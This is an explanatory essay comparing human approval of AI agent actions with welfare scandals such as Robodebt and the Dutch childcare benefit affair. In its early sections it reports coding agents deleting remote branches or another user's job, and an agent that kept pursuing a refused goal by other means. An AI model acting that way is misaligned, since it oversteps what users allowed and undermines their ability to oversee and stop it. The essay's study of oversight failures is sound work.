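# What automated welfare scandals reveal about human approval gates on AI agent actions

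## What a human approval gate is and how to tell whether it works

A human approval gate is a point in an automated process where a proposed action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. The term also covers systems in which a second program does the approving. Software companies use these gates with AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. Welfare agencies have long used a similar arrangement, in which a computer works out that a claimant owes money or belongs in a certain category and an official confirms the result before it takes effect. The gate is meant to stop wrong actions, but a person can review cases all day and stop almost none of them, and from outside this looks much like a gate that works.

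### What the user of an agent sees

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The actions matter here because an agent can delete old files, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer about them.

Coding agents give the plainest example. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. Sometimes it goes beyond what the programmer asked for, which is usually called overreach. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several cases from the internal incident log of Anthropic, the AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server,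 though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name without establishing whose it was.

The gate against overreach is the permission prompt, the message in which an agent asks its user to allow one action. In the example that Anthropic prints in its documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four answers:

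- Yes. The command runs and the agent carries on.
- Yes, and don't ask again. The command runs, and the program saves a rule that lets matching commands through without a prompt, in later sessions as well.
- Yes, and switch to automatic review. From then on a second AI model checks the agent's actions in the user's place.
- No. The agent stops and waits for the user, unless the user typed a reason along with the refusal. In that case the agent receives the reason and keeps working.

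Refusing a request blocks one action, but the agent may still pursue the same goal by other means. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

Some other products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which the reviewer can edit the proposed action as well as approve or reject it.

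### Where the official sits

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories by age, education, work history and similar data. The category determined how much support a person got. An adviser at the job centre supervised the result and had the authority to change it. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists obstacles to doing so: heavy workloads, limited training, no clear guidance on when to override, and in some offices a manager who discouraged or forbade overriding. The adviser's position resembles that of a programmer answering an AI agent's permission prompt, because both receive a finished proposal from a machine and need less effort to agree than to disagree.

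Not every person near a computer is in that position, and it helps to separate three arrangements.

When **no person reviews the action beforehand**, the computer's output takes effect directly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) of a system that works out by itself whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. An agent whose user has switched off the approval prompts works the same way. Someone may read the logs or hear an appeal, but only after the action has happened.

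**A person confirms.** The machine produces a complete answer, and a person approves or rejects it. The Polish adviser and the programmer at the prompt are both examples.

**A person decides, with the machine's advice.** In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The nearest equivalent with agents is an arrangement in which the user, whom Feng and colleagues call an "operator", does the planning and asks the agent for help.

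There are finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Three levels are enough here because the trouble lies on the border between confirming and deciding. An official who has full power to decide but adopts the machine's suggestion every time is in practice only confirming. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a borrowed term.

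Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes it harder for reviewers to simply agree with a model by hiding its finding from them. New claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance payment, and a model scores the requests for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that requests rated high risk go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in cases from a control group.

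### How a bad proposal gets a yes

Rubber-stamping means approving without considering whether to approve. The reviewer may be alert and may even distrust the machine, but has a quota to meet or a manager who dislikes refusals. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes European data-protection guidelines that treat a decision as fully automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result.

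In automation bias, by contrast, the reviewer does think about the case but tends to follow the machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The classic definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction.

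An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, shows how strongly machine advice can sway even professionals who have the evidence in front of them. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside a category that they believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so the figures measure the effect of supposed machine advice in a test, not any hospital's error rate.

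Approval fatigue is the fall in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. A reviewer who judges the third request well might hardly consider the two-hundredth. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep a project moving rather than confidence in the agent.

In practice these failures overlap, and fatigue probably leads to rubber-stamping more often than not, but they need different fixes. Reducing the number of prompts should help a tired reviewer but not a radiologist who trusts the machine's suggestion. Hiding the machine's answer, as the DWP does, counters automation bias by leaving the reviewer nothing to defer to, but it would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides. Nor can the failures be distinguished from a log of approvals, because each is recorded as an approval.

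A gate can also fail through no fault of the reviewer, because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the reviewer can't see however carefully they read the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

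### Counting what gets through

Three rates describe a gate's performance, and people often quote one as if it were another.

- The **approval rate** is the share of all proposed actions that the reviewer approves.
- The **override rate** is the share of automated outputs that staff change or reject. At a gate that offers only yes or no, it is whatever the approval rate leaves over.
- The **catch rate** is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer stops.

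Only the catch rate bears directly on safety. It enters a short formula:

harm let through = number of actions × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate)

If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 1% are harmful, ten harmful actions go through when there is no gate. A reviewer who catches 80% of them stops eight and lets through two (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2). A reviewer who catches 10% lets through nine (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9), and so answers 1,000 requests to stop one harmful action.

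If neither reviewer ever refuses a harmless action, the good one approves 992 of the 1,000 actions (99.2%) and the poor one approves 999 (99.9%). Few people would notice that gap on a dashboard, yet the poor reviewer approves four and a half times as many harmful actions. A third reviewer could refuse eight harmless actions at random, approve all ten harmful ones, and also finish on 99.2%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone shows little about how well they review them. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the prompts were harmful, and Anthropic itself supposes that most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

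The override rate is somewhat more useful because it limits how high the catch rate can be. Reviewers cannot catch more bad proposals than they reject or change in total, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the share of proposals that are wrong. If officials override 1% of a computer's findings and an independent re-check later shows that 10% were wrong, the officials caught at most a tenth of the errors. A low override rate can therefore show that a gate is failing, if the error rate is known, but a high one does not show that it works. France's data-protection regulator, CNIL (2024), points out that some reviewers reject a system's suggestions on principle, which produces many overrides without improving decisions. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The catch rate therefore has to be read alongside the share of harmless proposals the reviewer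 blocks, since blocking one may leave a claimant unpaid.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad without relying on the reviewer's verdict. An experimenter can plant bad proposals among the ordinary ones, or an auditor can re-examine a sample of finished cases. Waiting for complaints takes less work, but it misses every error that nobody notices.

The formula counts harmful actions but not how much damage they do, so losing a scratch file counts the same as losing a database. Its terms also affect one another. More prompts can mean less attention to each and a lower catch rate. The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. If that doubled the share of harmful actions to 2%, the reviewer with the 10% catch rate would let through 18 harmful actions per 1,000, compared with ten if the system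 were better tested and had no reviewer.

### Why welfare, and what is wrong with learning from scandals

Welfare agencies make a huge number of decisions. The DWP paid 1.4 million Universal Credit advances in 2024–25, so an error in one case in a thousand would mean 1,400 wrong decisions a year. A wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Because the state is responsible, failures leave public records, such as sworn testimony, internal memos, court judgments and audits, of a kind that private software companies seldom have to produce.

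Scandals are a skewed sample of welfare schemes because they include only the schemes that failed. Australia held an inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts by computer, because it had gone badly wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into a scheme in which officials caught the errors. The features that scandals share therefore may not have caused them. If nine in ten welfare schemes relied on hurried officials, about nine in ten scandals would feature hurried officials even if hurry did no harm. A well-documented scandal can still establish that a certain kind of check can fail, and how it failed step by step, but not how often such checks fail.

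The DWP's fraud model is a useful contrast because it is not a scandal. The campaign group Foxglove pressed the department about the algorithm for three years. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a caseworker reviews every case without seeing the risk score, and that Foxglove could not prove that the algorithm decides anything. That is encouraging, but it does not show how often caseworkers catch the model's mistakes. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the rejections that follow from the model's flags at about 2,300 a year, but we cannot calculate the override rate without the number of cases flagged. The department also counts a referral as correct when the official declines the payment, so wrongly refusing a legitimate claimant would count as a success. The control cases, which are selected at random,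 are better evidence. The DWP says the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. Since the officials do not know which cases the model picked, that difference means they are probably reading the files and not just refusing every case.

Other kinds of evidence can fill in what scandals leave out. Inquiries explain how failures happen, and re-checked decisions and override records measure some of those mechanisms. Court rulings and data-protection law address when a signature counts as a decision. Experiments with officials isolate the effect of the machine's advice. Usage records and trials of agent approvals address the same questions for AI agents' permission prompts.

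## A public inquiry into a scheme that removed the human check

Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. For part of that time, no official looked at a debt before the department demanded repayment. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

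Officials worked through Robodebt cases by hand for a year before the automation, and staff returned to them afterwards, but the rule for calculating a debt hardly changed. Robodebt is therefore also evidence about whether a human check corrects a wrong rule, although people tend to remember it as the case in which nobody checked the computer.

### How the computer arrived at a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnight by fortnight. The tax office holds a coarser figure, the total that an employer paid someone over a year or over some stated period within it. The Royal Commission's own overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the scheme put the two together:

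1. A computer compared the employer's total with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked them to explain the gap online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't supply details that the department accepted, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the computer spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period. For a full year, it divided by 26.
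4. Wherever the averaged figure was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the benefit as overpaid. The overpayments added up to a debt, often with a 10% penalty on top.
5. The department took the money out of current benefits or asked for repayments. It could also send debt collectors or seize a tax refund.

Someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December (thirteen fortnights at A$2,000), lose the job, and claim benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings for those months. If the employer has given the whole financial year as the period of work, averaging credits them with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing. If an income of A$1,000 would have cut the fortnightly benefit by A$400, the computer calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. The penalty adds A$520, bringing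 the debt to A$5,720.

In this example, the employer reported the right total, the recipient reported the right zeros, and 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. The mistake is treating an annual total as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. An official who checked the inputs and the arithmetic would find no errors.

Averaging does no harm to a person on a steady wage, and it sometimes favoured people with uneven earnings, as Glenn (2017) noted in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. (Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against federal agencies.) But Human Services had reason to know that averaging seldom gave the right answer. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services' own analysis in 2014 compared averaged debts with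 debts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% of them differed. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of debts were inflated, but it was still a very bad result for a method that was about to produce hundreds of thousands of debts.

### What compliance officers used to do

Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. The matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and the department investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. A compliance officer decided each case, starting by reading the file and contacting the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get more detailed pay records from the employer. Officers seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information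 suggesting that the result would be about right.

This work was slow, and the new scheme cut it. Glenn reports that Human Services planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, some 39 times the old number. It could manage that many only by dropping most of the work in each one. The officials who designed the scheme knew they were removing this work. One of them, Tenille Collins, told the Royal Commission that the department had averaged income before, though never on this scale, and that the important difference this time was that "we weren't even going to attempt to go to employers" (The New Daily, 2023).

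Recipients became responsible for finding evidence and might have to account for earnings from five years earlier, even though the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

The online phase began with a limited release in July 2016, and from September the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. In pilots the year before, about 60% of recipients had not responded. Some had moved house, and others had stopped checking an old account. The system averaged their income anyway. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of everyone who had been through the online process, had debts calculated from averaged earnings.

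AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase. The Commission also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the report's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That reading is hard to accept without some additions, because other phases did have a human in the loop.

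### Officials with the same rule

| Period | Who handled a case | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | An officer investigated and could question the employer | Seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | An officer applied the new approach by hand | A dramatic increase |
| Online phase, to early 2017 | Normally nobody | 76% of people who went through the process |
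| 2017 to 2019 | Staff took calls and carried out a manual step before averaging | About 52% to 66% of debts, depending on the year |

In July 2015, while programmers were still building the online system, Human Services had its staff begin "applying the same approach manually", in Glenn's words. They handled 100,000 discrepancies this way. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, described the briefing in a podcast, *The woman who exposed Robodebt*. She and her colleagues learned that they would raise debts by averaging tax data, a method they had always tried to avoid, and that they should no longer look at recipients' files. An officer might have learned from those files that a person had worked for only half the year.

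*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in early 2016 Taylor warned that the department was asking officers to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She took her concerns to her supervisor, an internal help desk, her director and her assistant director. In January 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The same day Taylor emailed her, Campbell emailed staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts, which the Commission found to be false. Taylor retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports.

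Taylor was alert, had the expertise, and distrusted the method, so this was not automation bias or fatigue. She had no way to make her objection count against the rule.

Other staff had similar experiences. According to Riotact (2023), one former employee wrote to the Commission that colleagues at a service centre recognised averaging as illegal and unfair from the first day. The article also describes a culture of fear in the department. The main public-service union sent letters to ministers and executives but got little meaningful response. *Robodebt* (2022), a post on a law blog, quotes a Senate committee's account of employees who could not override the automated processes.

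By early 2017 newspapers were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, restored some of the human work by requiring an official to carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averaged income. In February the department also paused averaging for people partway through a review, but resumed it in August. The New Daily (2024) reported that Australia's public service commissioner later found Campbell had caused the resumption.

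The changes of 2017 did do some good. In the second half of 2016 about 20% of the letters had led to no debt, and in the phase that followed the share rose to about 48%. Presumably more people managed to explain the gap before the department charged them. The manual step can't take all the credit, because the department had also rewritten the letters and made it easier to reach someone by telephone. But where the department did raise a debt, it still used averaging more than half the time. (The 76% in the table is a share of people and the later figures are shares of debts, so the fall between them is only a rough guide.)

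The restored staff let so many cases through partly because the policy still allowed averaging. In the Commission's view, Tudge wanted the system to work better but also wanted to repair its public image, and he wasn't open to changing its fundamental features. Department officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for cases in which the recipient had supplied nothing better, so an official who averaged the income of anyone who hadn't answered was following the policy correctly. Many of the people who took on the extra work were also new. The government didn't want to increase the number of permanent public servants, so Human Services used short-term contracts and labour-hire firms, and some staff told the Commission that they felt at risk of making incorrect decisions.

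The targets pulled the same way. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required a higher number of interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). Her evidence concerns the programme as a whole and doesn't establish that individual officers had quotas. But the government had counted on savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, and every debt that an officer declined to raise would have come out of that total. (In the event the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million.)

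People who disputed a debt could ask for a review, but here too, correcting individual cases did not change the rule. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the inquiry that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. She also described a view within the department that it could rely on tax office data when it could not contact an employer, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It followed such rulings in the individual cases and looked for other evidence in them, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Bundy had not read the March ruling. She told the inquiry that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000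 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

An AI agent that works around a refused request also treats the refusal as settling only that case. The Robodebt Royal Commission wrote that the scheme's failure was so systemic that individual review "could make no impression" on it. Putting an official back into the process could sometimes rescue a case. But the rule itself would have changed only if someone had collected the refusals and shown them to a person with the authority to stop income averaging, and the department's managers did close to the opposite.

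### What the Cabinet committee read

Most of the ministers who originally approved averaging probably did not know they had done so. In late 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. Lawyers there advised that debts from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. In January 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, reworded a draft briefing for the minister so that it no longer mentioned "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning". The final version, which the social services minister Scott Morrison signed on 20 February, stated that the plan would need new legislation, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason.

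That warning was also missing from the proposal that went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee a month later, on 25 March. The proposal did not mention averaging. It included an answer that no legislation was required and a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal, which was one of 51 from the social services portfolio.

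A minister could have read every word carefully and still approved an unlawful scheme. The form's checklist included the question "Is legislation required?", and people wrongly took a "no" to mean that lawyers had checked and found no legal obstacle.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that Marise Payne, the minister for human services, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal. Morrison was not, because he had signed the February briefing and could see that the proposal contradicted it. In the Commission's view, he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask the obvious question. The Commission recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the proposal itself, so that ministers would no longer have only the department's summary of the legal position.

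A misleading description leaves the people approving a proposal just as badly informed whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Two less senior officials, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, were involved in removing averaging from the proposal and adding the "no change" sentence, and the Commission was unable to conclude that either intended to mislead Cabinet.

### What the Ombudsman heard

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was one of the best chances to end the scheme. The investigators rightly included the question of whether Robodebt complied with the law. On 16 January they met officials from Social Services, including the deputy secretary Serena Wilson, who knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Two days later a colleague of Wilson's asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort. The department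 sent the Ombudsman the new opinion but withheld the 2014 advice.

The investigators had a second chance to examine the issue. Human Services had separately given them the February 2015 briefing, where new legislation was listed as a requirement, and they asked what had become of that requirement. Social Services then gave them the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax office's figures. This was untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity. It was also irrelevant, because an average isn't evidence of a recipient's actual income, even if the recipient has a chance to correct it.

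The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was "operating in line with legislative requirements". He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight. Glenn's report of April 2017 found the debts to be "accurate, based on the information which is available to [Human Services] at the time". That is literally true in the worked example above, because A$5,200 follows correctly from the annual total. The report criticised the letters, the telephone service and the website, but did not address whether the scheme was legal. Ministers and officials cited it for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Pratt had relied on his staff, the Ombudsman on Pratt, and the ministers on the Ombudsman, and none of them had established that the law permitted averaging.

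Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts the main responsibility for the illegality on heads of legal services who did not pass on their staff's doubts and on senior leaders who did not press for advice. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that income averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Human Services did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised that such averages could not establish a debt.

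The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, which published its findings in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The investigators found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Those officers were also reviewers and had already objected once to averaging. The investigators found that the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They referred nobody for prosecution because they concluded that the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence by either Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt.

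The same dependence exists at an AI agent's permission prompt. If the agent describes its own command, the party seeking approval controls much of what the approver knows. A programmer has one advantage over the Cabinet committee, because the prompt also shows the exact command. That helps only if the command reveals what will happen, and a command to run setup.py doesn't. Morrison's case suggests that a second account of the proposal from someone with no stake in its approval might help instead, though somebody would still have to compare the two accounts.

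### The remedies did not include a human check on every decision

The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automated decisions, and neither requires an official to approve each decision. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people would have a clear path to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it asks the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

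The flaw in Robodebt was a rule that fits in one sentence, and an outside expert who read "divide the annual income by 26" could have spotted it without opening a case file. An auditor could also have noticed that tribunal members kept setting debts aside for the same reason, a pattern that officials handling one case at a time were unlikely to see.

The government accepted all 56 recommendations that it counted, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. But some asked it only to consider a change, so accepting them did not commit it to making one. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed on either point, and described newer systems in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the computer decides again. The National Anti-Corruption Commission does consider the recommendations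 on Cabinet proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman to have been implemented. Terry Carney, who made the tribunal ruling of March 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural sources of the risk. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since examined automation again in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, which concerns payments to job seekers.

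### What an inquiry can establish

Few researchers will ever have the access to an approval process that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. The Commission explains that direct evidence of what had happened was often lacking, so it quoted emails and briefs at length to show how it reached its conclusions. These records are strong evidence of how the approval process worked. For example, successive drafts of the Cabinet proposal show when the word "averaging" disappeared, which no survey of officials or log of approvals would have shown.

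Motive is harder to establish. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent. The anti-corruption investigators examined her conduct in the same events and made no finding of corruption. These results are compatible because corrupt conduct has its own legal definition, but they are a reason to trust what the documents show about the process more than anyone's reading of a person's intentions.

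An inquiry of this kind can't measure how often human checks catch errors. The Commission warned against assuming that the staff it heard from were typical. The old investigations look far better than what replaced them, but that judgement is based on the steps officers took, and a good procedure can still produce wrong debts. A failed scheme also can't show how often similar checks succeed elsewhere. Robodebt was an unusual failure because its rule was unreliable for almost anyone with irregular earnings, whereas most people who answer an AI agent's permission prompts are dealing with a system that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong.

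## Inquiries into schemes that kept an official in the process

In the online phase of Robodebt, normally nobody checked a debt before the government demanded the money. Two other schemes harmed people even though an official was involved. Dutch tax officials reviewed claims for childcare benefit that a computer had scored as risky, and Australian officials spoke to job seekers before a computer cancelled their payments. In each case, investigators found a specific reason why the official's involvement did so little good.

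### How the Dutch model picked families

The Netherlands reimburses part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low ones. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards, so even careful parents may have to pay some of it back. The government hardened its approach after the press reported benefit fraud around 2011, and in 2013 the tax authority introduced a risk classification model, a program that estimated how likely an application was to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) sets out how the model worked, relying mostly on an investigation that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in July 2020:

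1. The developers compared past applications that were correct with past applications that were not. The resulting model used several dozen risk factors.
2. Each factor that applied to a new application added one or more points, depending on its weight.
3. The points added up to a risk score.
4. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster.

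The model was also self-learning, which means that it could change how it scored people without a programmer changing it.

A Dutch official who opened a high-scoring file knew that it was among the riskiest but was not told which of the several dozen factors had put it there. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also withholds information from its reviewers, but it hides the score itself, doesn't tell them that a model sent the case, and mixes in control cases. The Dutch arrangement was close to the worst combination, because the official had a reason for suspicion and no way to test it. If the screen had shown that a score came mostly from the declared childcare hours and the applicant's citizenship, the official could have checked the hours and objected to the use of citizenship.

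Officials asked parents for more evidence, but when parents asked what was wrong or missing, they often got no answer. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. Even if the authority had wanted to help, an official who didn't know what had raised the score could hardly have told parents what to send.

Selection by the model also suspended a family's payments immediately, with no approval gate. The official's judgement affected only later steps, such as the fraud label and the demand for repayment.

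A case study from the University of Antwerp differs from Amnesty's account of the human role. It describes two algorithms, one that found mistakes in parents' documents and one that selected people for audits, and reports that benefits stopped without any assessment by a tax official. The accounts may differ partly because suspensions were immediate, and a family whose payments stopped before anyone opened its file had in effect dealt only with a computer. Amnesty's account seems more reliable on whether officials reviewed the selected files at all, because it cites the Data Protection Authority's investigation for each step.

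### Small errors and full repayment

An official who ignored the score and reviewed the file carefully might find that the contract with the childcare provider was missing a signature, or that the parents had paid their share of the fees late or not quite in full. Any of these was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments.

For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €20,000 a year receives €19,200 at the 96% rate and must pay the other €800 itself. If it pays only €700, it must return the full €19,200 because it is €100 short. A high-income family that makes the same mistake must return about €6,660, roughly a third as much. The rule therefore hit poor families hardest, although nobody had written it with that aim.

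It also made errors very easy to find. If an honest family has to get 20 details right and has a 97% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a perfect file is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of honest families would have at least one error. (These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.) A thorough official would find grounds for full repayment in nearly half of the files, even if they had been chosen at random. The tax authority could easily have mistaken this for proof that the model was good at finding fraud. The University of Antwerp case study makes a similar point about the algorithm that checked documents. It was extremely accurate, and in a system with no tolerance for mistakes, its accuracy created the first large group of victims.

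Once an official had labelled someone a fraudster, the tax authority added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if the person had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It based this finding about intent on the amounts alone and did not verify it. The family in the example above would have met both conditions. People with the second label could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

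The tax authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost.

The tax authority read the law on income-related benefits as leaving no room for proportionality, the principle that a penalty should fit the error, so a missing signature could lead to a debt of €19,200. Parents could appeal to a court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading several times, according to the University of Antwerp case study. The rulings must have mattered inside the tax authority too, because an official who wanted to ask for €100 instead of €19,200 would have been arguing against the court.

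In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on the affair. The committee did not accept that the statute had left everyone without a choice, and it criticised the administrative judges for helping to sustain a harsher approach than the law strictly required. The cabinet resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch anti-fraud policy more broadly, published its report in February 2024. The report, whose title translates as *Blind to People and the Law*, found fault with parliament, the government and the courts.

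### Nationality in the score and in the office

One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, which is hard to defend given that the answer "no" raised the score. According to the University of Antwerp case study, the Data Protection Authority also compared two fictitious applicants who differed only in that one was Dutch, and the model gave the non-Dutch applicant the higher risk score.

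Officials also used nationality without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, so the alert covered at most 2.5% of those investigated. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The case study argues that investigations like these made the model biased, because the model kept learning from past cases. If officials check every file in one group and a tenth of the files in another, they will record ten times as many errors per person in the first group, even when both groups are equally careful. A program trained on those records will then score the first group as riskier.

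Some of the bias here came from the humans, even though people usually propose human review as a remedy for a biased machine. Showing officials the reasons for each score would have revealed the use of citizenship, and someone might have complained. But it might have made no difference in an office where colleagues already considered foreigners suspicious.

### How much of the harm came from the model

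The sources emphasize different parts of the scandal. Amnesty International focuses on the model and on discrimination, but it calls the model a small, important and underreported part of the scandal and does not attribute all of the harm to it. The University of Antwerp case study treats the algorithms as one factor among legal, political and economic ones, and its first lesson is that automating a flawed process magnifies the flaws. The parliamentary inquiries focused mostly on lawmakers, policy and the courts.

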